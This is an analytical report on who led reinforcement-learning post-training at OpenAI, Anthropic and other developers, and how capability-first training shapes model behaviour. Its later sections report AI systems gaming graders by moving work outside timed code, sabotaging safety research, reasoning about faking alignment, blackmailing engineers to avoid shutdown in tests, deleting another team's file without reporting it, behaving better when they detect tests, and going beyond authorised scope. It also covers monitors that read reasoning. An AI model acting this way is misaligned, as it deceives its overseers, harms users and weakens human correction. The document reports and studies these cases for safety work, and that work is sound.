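Process supervision was also meant to make models safer. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, and John Schulman, who had invented PPO and led much of the company's RLHF work, helped write "Let's Verify Step by Step". The paper argues that rewarding steps people approve of is safer than rewarding whatever reaches the right answer, and that this safer method also performed better. It calls this a negative alignment tax, the opposite of InstructGPT's benchmark losses. The experiment used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so it didn't test what happens when a model trains against them.

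"Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023) provides the best counterexample to the idea that game researchers created reasoning models. Four of its authors, Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman and Sutskever, are among o1's foundational contributors. A fifth, Bowen Baker, appears lower on the contributor list, and two others, Leike and Schulman, had left for Anthropic before o1's release.

The group's people and the problems they worked on clearly mattered to o1, but its earlier methods may have mattered less. Lightman says they had built several systems specifically for mathematics, and that an early model trained with the new method outscored them all. Its reasoning also looked different, because it would stop, recognise an error and go back. Until then, Lightman had been less convinced than Brown. OpenAI has not said whether it rewarded individual reasoning steps when training o1. DeepSeek tried step-level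 rewards for R1 but dropped them because steps were hard to define and to judge reliably, and the policy could easily exploit the judge.

The two groups overlapped. Before turning to mathematics, Cobbe had built simple video games to test whether reinforcement learning programs could handle levels they had never seen. Tworek, Chen and Kaiser, three of o1's research leaders, co-wrote the 2021 work on school problems. Leike and other alignment researchers also used games when they first demonstrated the modern form of RLHF in 2017, several years before InstructGPT, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. A background in games therefore doesn't reliably distinguish the people who wanted more capable models from those who wanted safer ones.

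### DeepSeek's route

DeepSeek is a different kind of counterexample because it had no comparable group of famous game researchers. Daya Guo, first author of the R1 paper, had worked on language models for code, and Zhihong Shao, first author of *DeepSeekMath*, had worked on reasoning in language models. They and their colleagues matched much of o1's performance within about four months of its announcement.

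They had an easier task in one respect, since o1 had already shown that large-scale reinforcement learning could work. They also used methods from deep reinforcement learning, because GRPO descends from PPO, which Schulman and colleagues had tested on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. But anyone could learn those methods from published papers. A career in game-playing research seems to better explain who was ready to invest heavily before the results were clear than who could build a reasoning model afterwards.

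### Different bets since o1

The researchers now disagree about where reinforcement learning should go next. Brown is still extending thinking time. In Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), a September interview, he describes using teams of agents to think in parallel when a single chain of thought would take too long. OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, with 10,000 agents that used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A single agent at the same speed would have needed about a century. Brown says parallel work is less efficient because no agent has all the information.

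Silver has moved away from language models. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls his company, Ineffable Intelligence, "anti-LLM" and says it is building reinforcement learning "superlearners". The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and has since hired three of Silver's former AlphaStar colleagues, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its approach is closer to AlphaZero's than to o1's, but the company has not yet shown that it works outside games.

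机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) describes Tworek as once among the strongest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, but reports that Tworek now thinks it has not led to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. According to 许, Tworek still considers large-scale reinforcement learning a necessary step but now sees the transformer as the main bottleneck. Core Automation is looking for a replacement that can keep learning while people use it, and has coding agents run many of the experiments.

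## Who runs the largest post-training runs

OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, but researchers from the company's older reinforcement learning projects led o1. It is partly true that capability teams at OpenAI, whose main job is to improve what models can do, took over the largest post-training runs from teams founded to make models behave as intended. The same claim is hard to test at Anthropic, where the same people have often done both jobs.

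All the evidence about who runs these projects has gaps. Contributor lists show who worked on a model but not whose view prevailed in disagreements. Reporting lines show who can overrule whom, but they change often and become public mostly through leaked memos. Job descriptions give the purpose of a role, which may differ from the holder's daily work. Staff accounts are the best source on how decisions were made, but people who leave unhappy tend to talk more than people who stay.

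### OpenAI before reasoning models

In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated by alignment, showed that a system could learn a goal from human comparisons when nobody could write the goal down. Five years later, Christiano and Leike co-wrote the InstructGPT paper with John Schulman, the inventor of PPO, who came instead from general reinforcement learning research. The GPT-4 credits also list capability and safety teams under one heading.

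OpenAI's alignment team was in charge of reinforcement learning on language models when that work took little compute and few people. The team never ran OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning project. The Dota 2 project had used far more compute than InstructGPT's reinforcement learning did.

Post-training began to move out of that team before reasoning models existed. Barret Zoph, who had worked on language models at Google, joined OpenAI shortly before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He later described building a post-training team from scratch with Schulman and others. Zoph left in September 2024 but had returned by early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Liam Fedus, one of o1's research leaders, ran post-training after Zoph until early 2025.

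Schulman, one of the new group's founders, had done as much as almost anyone to build RLHF. The group's job was to get models ready for a product with millions of users, so it is hard to call this first move a takeover.

### A separate programme for reasoning

None of o1's seven research leaders came from the alignment team. Two of them now hold OpenAI's top research posts, Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist and Mark Chen as chief research officer. Their programme's runs grew far larger than preference tuning had needed. Capability researchers therefore came to lead the largest post-training runs by building a new kind of run, not by taking over an existing large one from the alignment team.

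Some people worked on both sides. Ilya Sutskever, for example, helped start the reasoning work and also co-led OpenAI's best-known alignment team.

Safety researchers also helped train the reasoning models. In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method it used on its o-series models. The method teaches a model the text of its safety policies, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow them. Its authors included Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain and Mia Glaese, who all later led safety or alignment work at the company, and o1 researchers such as Jason Wei. Safety staff therefore directly influenced some of the rewards. But those rewards covered requests where a safety policy applied, and most of the training presumably went to mathematics, code and other checkable work.

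### The departures of 2024

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and Sutskever, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The team received about 1 to 2%, on older hardware, according to *Inside the memos behind OpenAI's safety retreat*, AllMind's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

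Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that safety culture had lost out to products. Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then ended the team as a separate unit. It told Bloomberg it was spreading the members across its research projects to pursue the same safety goals, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024).

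No large training run came under new leadership as a result, because Superalignment studied how to control future systems and didn't train ChatGPT or o1. Alignment researchers did lose a budget and two leaders senior enough to argue for more funding.

Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were still there in August. He said people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving as a coordinated group. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on whose work qualifies as AGI safety, but such departures would not show up in the company's formal structure.

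Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argued that such departures deserved attention because a researcher worried about AI risk would not lightly leave OpenAI, arguably the best place for them to work. It had the strongest models to study and plenty of money and talent. The argument is reasonable, but Leike gave up less than it seemed, because he joined Anthropic within weeks and could study frontier models there.

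Schulman's departure suggests the opposite. Schulman took over the leadership of alignment research after Leike left, then moved to Anthropic in August 2024. In a public note, Schulman cited a wish to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and denied leaving because OpenAI lacked support for alignment. Fortune (2024) reported that month's departures alongside older complaints about Altman, including former board member Helen Toner's accusation that Altman had misled the board about safety processes. A friendly farewell note is weak evidence that all was well, since people leaving a company seldom want a quarrel. But Leike was willing to have one, and Schulman had seen OpenAI from a more senior position.

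Capability researchers could lose these arguments too. Jerry Tworek, who led the overall research on o1, asked for more staff and compute for work on models that keep learning, and people close to Tworek said the leadership refused. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* describes a stand-off with Pachocki that followed. OpenAI was short of chips and turned down some of its most successful researchers, so a refused request for chips is, on its own, poor evidence of hostility to alignment.

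### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team with "alignment" in its name, the mission alignment team. Platformer reported that the team's seven employees moved elsewhere and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The change has little to do with post-training, because OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to train models.

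The changes to reporting lines matter more. By spring, safety reported to Chen and security to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), citing The Information. In July, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain took over as interim head.

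Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Chen described the change as a gain for safety. In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also quotes, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Chen also gave a practical reason in the memo to staff, writing that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner.

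Glaese's background in alignment complicates the press account. Before being put in charge of safety, Glaese was vice president of research and head of alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Earlier, at DeepMind, Glaese was first author of the 2022 paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF to be helpful and to follow rules against harmful replies. If safety already reported to Chen, the July change placed an alignment researcher between the safety teams and the chief research officer.

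Putting a safety team inside the research organisation could help or hurt. The team sees models earlier and can change how they are trained, which an outside inspector can't, but it also answers to people whose success depends on finishing the model. Much depends on whether Glaese can delay a run that Chen and Pachocki want, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

#### The dispute over the preparedness team

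OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, sets out the Financial Times's account and OpenAI's. They agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject, such as cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI says that these leaders all report to Jain and that the preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's original article, written before OpenAI replied, objects that no single team now looks at the risks as a whole. If all the leaders report to Jain, then Jain does, but one executive is not the same as a team that compares risks across subjects.

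Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several senior people who left around the same time, including Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's strongest models were going through a messy reorganisation when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sales and operations executives left in the same weeks, so the departures were not limited to safety staff.

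### Anthropic, where the categories overlap

Amodei and Tom Brown, two of Anthropic's co-founders, helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. Seven co-founders helped write the company's own RLHF study (Bai et al., 2022). One of the seven, Jared Kaplan, was already known for work on how language models improve with scale. Any classification of Kaplan as a capability researcher or an alignment researcher would be arbitrary, but it would decide whether Anthropic counts for or against the takeover claim.

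Kaplan's duties at Anthropic overlap in the same way. As chief science officer, Kaplan helps direct the research that makes Claude more capable. In October 2024 Kaplan also became responsible scaling officer, and in that role decided with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were good enough under the company's safety policy. Having one person do both jobs joins research and safety more closely than putting safety under research, which OpenAI's critics already object to.

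The leaders of reinforcement learning at Anthropic are harder to identify because the company has published no contributor list for Claude comparable to the one for o1. Sholto Douglas, who came from Google, said in a 2025 interview that he was working on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo, is also at the company. Neither came from alignment research. Leike helps lead a separate alignment science team. Amanda Askell, another InstructGPT author, leads work on Claude's character, and Anthropic's job listings have described an alignment fine-tuning team that trains models to be honest and to reason well about ethics. Below the founders, Anthropic seems to divide the work much as OpenAI does.

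Alignment staff do take part in training the released models. Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4 during training, according to the report it published with the model in May 2025. Early versions followed harmful instructions too readily. Anthropic traced part of the problem to a fine-tuning dataset it had accidentally left out, and corrected the omission. An alignment test thus changed the training, which is more useful than a warning about the finished model.

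Anthropic has leaders with backgrounds in alignment, but people at the company still disagree about its safety practices. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked those practices, and that several colleagues who stayed endorsed Coxon's concerns.

Founders' research interests also don't predict which company will slow down first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused some model work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on. OpenAI had just had a serious incident and had reason to doubt its safeguards, so the two companies' decisions aren't directly comparable. Still, the pause fits poorly with the idea that a developer's caution follows from its founders' research interests.

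### Other developers

A safety and alignment organisation at Google DeepMind, led by Anca Dragan, does both long-term research and the safety training of the Gemini models, according to a 2024 public post by its staff. Gemini's overall technical leaders have come from outside that organisation, and include Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar. As at OpenAI, alignment staff seem to be responsible for one part of a much larger training effort.

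Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of its members to the generative AI group. In 2025, Meta made Shengjia Zhao, a foundational contributor to o1, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. xAI was founded after ChatGPT's release, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin had worked on AlphaStar.

DeepSeek had no publicly known alignment team for capability researchers to take over from, and it added safety rewards to R1's training only near the end. This suggests that runs are capability-led by default when a developer starts training reasoning models from nothing. OpenAI's runs might have become capability-led even if every member of Superalignment had stayed.

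### The case that alignment staff lost influence

The people who choose the tasks and rewards for the largest post-training run affect a model more than those who add refusals afterwards. In InstructGPT's time, the alignment team chose nearly all of these tasks and rewards. By 2024, research leaders from outside alignment controlled the fastest-growing stage, and alignment staff supplied rewards for a small part of it, so their share of the influence would have shrunk even if none of them had been dismissed.

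In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it is "now applying" its core alignment techniques across more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. These techniques include better reward models for catching unsafe behaviour and training models to be honest about their actions. The wording implies that earlier runs used such techniques in fewer stages. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the runs it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. According to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face only a week after it happened.

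Researchers may also have more influence than organisation charts show. An OpenAI investor told Curi that top AI researchers are so scarce that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Staff at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But this bargaining power belongs to elite researchers in general, many of whom work on capabilities, and Curi's examples concern politics more than training. OpenAI also fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent.

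### The case for specialisation, and the power to stop a model

The size of the work could also explain the change in ownership. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was small enough for one team to manage, but a modern run has too many chips, environments and graders for that. Companies have also split capability work into groups for mathematics, software and search. On this view, alignment staff became specialists like everyone else, and their influence depends on whether they can stop a run or a release that goes wrong.

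In the summer of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer because it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

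The new rules give safety staff a standing role during training. An automated monitor watches all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the break-in. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it.

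Safety teams gained these powers only because of a serious failure, and they share them with research teams, but the powers directly affect the largest runs. A company would have no reason to page its safety staff about a training job at night if it had reduced their role to writing refusals.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain, by then head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

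*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes two alignment evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model it was meant to replace. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope it had been authorised to work in, and the other tested how it reported the actions it had taken. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was therefore not simply a response to dangerous hacking or biology skills.

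OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is good evidence that alignment results could stop a commercially important release. Rivals were releasing models every few months, and OpenAI had an initial public offering to prepare for. The decision came two months after the Financial Times said OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, and under the executive structure that critics had called a demotion for safety.

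It is weaker evidence about who made the decision. Jain's public explanation doesn't show whether the safety team could have insisted if Chen, Brockman or Altman had disagreed. After the break-in, executives also had their own reasons to avoid another embarrassment.

The case also raises a problem for the specialisation view. The faults appeared in an already trained model, after OpenAI had said it was applying alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. Safety staff could keep the model from customers, but they had not been able to get the training to produce a model they would approve.

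## What capability-first training does to model behaviour

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was too ready to deceive and to go beyond what users had asked. A model can pick up habits like these from the training that makes it good at its work. The developer wants the job done properly, but the verifier checks whether the tests pass. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards a model for passing the tests even when it hasn't done the job properly, which leads to reward hacking.

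### A program that only looks faster

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task was to speed up a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and the grader timed the result. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader was timing, and tailored its code to the test cases.

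Suppose the original routine takes ten seconds, and a model moves nine seconds of the work into code that runs before the timer starts. The grader records a tenfold speedup, but the user still waits ten seconds.

GRPO then makes the trick more common. Say a model makes 16 attempts at a hard version of this task. Fifteen look for a better algorithm and miss the target, and one moves the work and passes. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt gets −0.26. If half the attempts had passed, each passing attempt would have had an advantage of only +1. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the tasks where honest work succeeds least often, which are the tasks developers need for further progress. Tasks with broken tests are worse, because cheating may be the only way to pass them.

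Developers can close the loopholes they know about. Microsoft AI hides its tests and deletes a repository's later history. NIST, the US standards agency, found that agents evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, sometimes used outside information that would not be available in the situation the benchmark imitates. But better models also find loopholes that earlier models missed, so developers have to keep closing new ones.

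### How often current models cheat

Reward hacking is hard to count because people and model judges both miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a known loophole in each task so that a program can detect whether the agent used it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cheating.

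The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

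| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

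All these developers use reinforcement learning, so cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% are good evidence that the method doesn't necessarily make a model cheat often. The rates for Google's models alone differ by a factor of almost eight. Something developers control, such as the quality of their environments or the alignment training they add, must make a large difference. The method still creates an incentive to cheat, and no model in the table has a rate of zero. A company that gave agents 10,000 tasks a day would get about 80 dishonest results daily if the 0.8% rate carried over to its work.

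That condition is doubtful. Gray Swan averages results over 25 scenarios, which can hide a serious weakness in one kind of task. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, close to the two Claude models' results. Rates also vary between tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on the unfinished benchmark behind the LessWrong post, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

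Fable 5.2 may also behave better when it recognises a test. In one environment designed to tempt models, it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, some of the improvement in published rates could come from models getting better at spotting tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from memorising them, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested.

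### From cheating to sabotage

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also starts to misbehave in other ways, which would matter more than the cheating itself. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on text that included descriptions of ways to cheat on coding tests. They then ran reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Claude's training, chosen because those cheats would work in them. Throughout the run, they tested the model for unrelated kinds of misbehaviour that the training never rewarded.

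The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point in training its scores on all the misbehaviour tests got sharply worse. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary chat-based safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

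The researchers prevented most of this by adding a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these environments. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting. It probably works because text written by people links cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so a model trained to break the rules becomes more like a character who breaks rules in general. When the prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats is following instructions, so its cheating no longer implies that kind of character.

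The researchers made cheating much easier to learn than usual by describing the cheats beforehand and picking environments where they worked. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model learns to cheat heavily, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Researchers at the UK institute ran a follow-up outside Anthropic's systems. The title of their account, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom), suggests a more limited effect. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training also went on to more serious misbehaviour.

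#### Cheating by example

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, using about 20,000 agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy.

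Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Agents told that only the visible tests matter may have taken this as permission to cheat, much as the models in Anthropic's experiment did, which would make the first-round figure less worrying. The effect of seeing a teammate cheat is harder to excuse, and it means that a low cheating rate for one agent working alone, which is what most benchmarks measure, may not predict how a team will behave.

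### Training models to follow written principles

Companies try to counter these effects by training for desired behaviour in the same pipeline. In the first of two stages in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A second model selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

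In the second stage, a judge model with access to the policy gives each answer a score, which reinforcement learning uses as the reward. The judge sees the answer but not the reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to avoid giving the model being trained an incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good.

In its first use, the method made models better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, later tried it on a problem closer to reward hacking. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they taught o3 and o4-mini principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information a user would want. Across 26 tests unlike the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the trained models also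 recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this accounted for part of the drop.

#### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's most detailed account of its own methods. It starts from the finding that Claude 4 models, when tested in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether reinforcement learning had caused this, either through badly chosen rewards for behaviour or as a side effect of capability training.

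The researchers now mostly attribute the misbehaviour to a gap in Claude 4's training in good behaviour, nearly all of which came from ordinary chat with no examples of an agent using tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic story, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour even in a model without the new training. Capability training therefore doesn't explain every fault in an agent, but it did help create this gap by turning chat models into agents before the older safety training had been adapted to them.

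The obvious fix was to train on similar dilemmas in which the model does the right thing. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
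| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on good reasons helped much more than training on good actions alone, which had little effect. The data in the last row only shows the model giving advice in a chat, yet it worked as well for agents as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

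The advice data also improved the model on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Data resembling the tests generalised less well. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such data, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on data that resembles the tests is risky because it improves the test results but leaves most of the problem in place.

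Another approach used documents instead of conversations. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model on text about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, none of them about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can also change the effect of later training. Two models trained on different specifications learned different values from identical fine-tuning.

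#### What the results leave open

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of the documents survived reinforcement learning, but they tested this on a small model, using only environments designed to teach harmlessness. This was an easy test because the rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. A long run on coding tasks with loopholes would be a harder one. Anthropic has used the methods in all its released models since Opus 4.5. Those models do go through capability training, and Anthropic has seen improvements, but it changed other things at the same time.

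The researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, so developers still have to fix the rewards.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is gloomier about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This conflicts only partly with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct training generalised badly, though with some exceptions. Lindsey was writing seven months later, when Anthropic had more experience with stronger models, so the statement probably deserves more weight as a description of the usual case. The blackmail experiments are better evidence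 that the usual case can be improved.

Cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models give some reason for caution. Anthropic investigated them in 2026 and could not find a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in newer models, which it suspects is due to better reinforcement learning and alignment environments. But its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for this problem, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

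### Could a limit on pretraining make things worse?

These risks matter for Pachocki's proposal to pace AI development by pretraining loss. Companies would agree on limits and stay within each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that such limits would not restrict reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses but very different abilities, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", a remark that The Rupture Brief quotes in its 2026 article *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*.

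The argument has two parts, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. The first part, that companies would turn to reinforcement learning, seems very likely because they have already done so once without a limit on loss. Ivanov estimates from open models that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies.

The second part of the claim is that ability gained through reinforcement learning is more dangerous than the same ability gained through pretraining. Kaplan treats the evidence for this as preliminary. Anthropic's 2025 experiment shows how reinforcement learning can go wrong, but nobody has published a comparison of two equally capable models, one with better pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning. Gray Swan's rates can't provide that comparison because they don't show how much pretraining or reinforcement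 learning each model received.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept the first part but still support the limit. They think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing base models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. In their view, this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, because companies could add limits on other kinds of training later. The proposal would do harm if it replaced a better rule, but they consider that the smaller risk.

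They are more worried that companies would keep inventing better pretraining methods while the limit held and then use them all at once when it ended. Letting post-training continue, which troubles Kaplan, would reduce this danger a little because the jump at the end would be smaller.

### Reading the reasoning

Ability gained through reinforcement learning is arguably also safer, because a reasoning model does much of its work in text that a developer can read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4o look for cheating by a stronger model during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught about 60% of the cheating the researchers were looking for when it could see only the model's actions, and about 95% when it could also read the reasoning, because the stronger model often wrote that it was going to cheat.

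If long written reasoning produces most of a model's ability, a monitor has more to read than it would with a better base model, which can do more before it writes anything. On this view, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards models that are easier to check, which is nearly the opposite of Kaplan's worry.

The advantage seems to be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both companies had improved their pretraining and their reinforcement learning by then, so it is unclear which was responsible. If it was mainly pretraining, the case for a limit is stronger.

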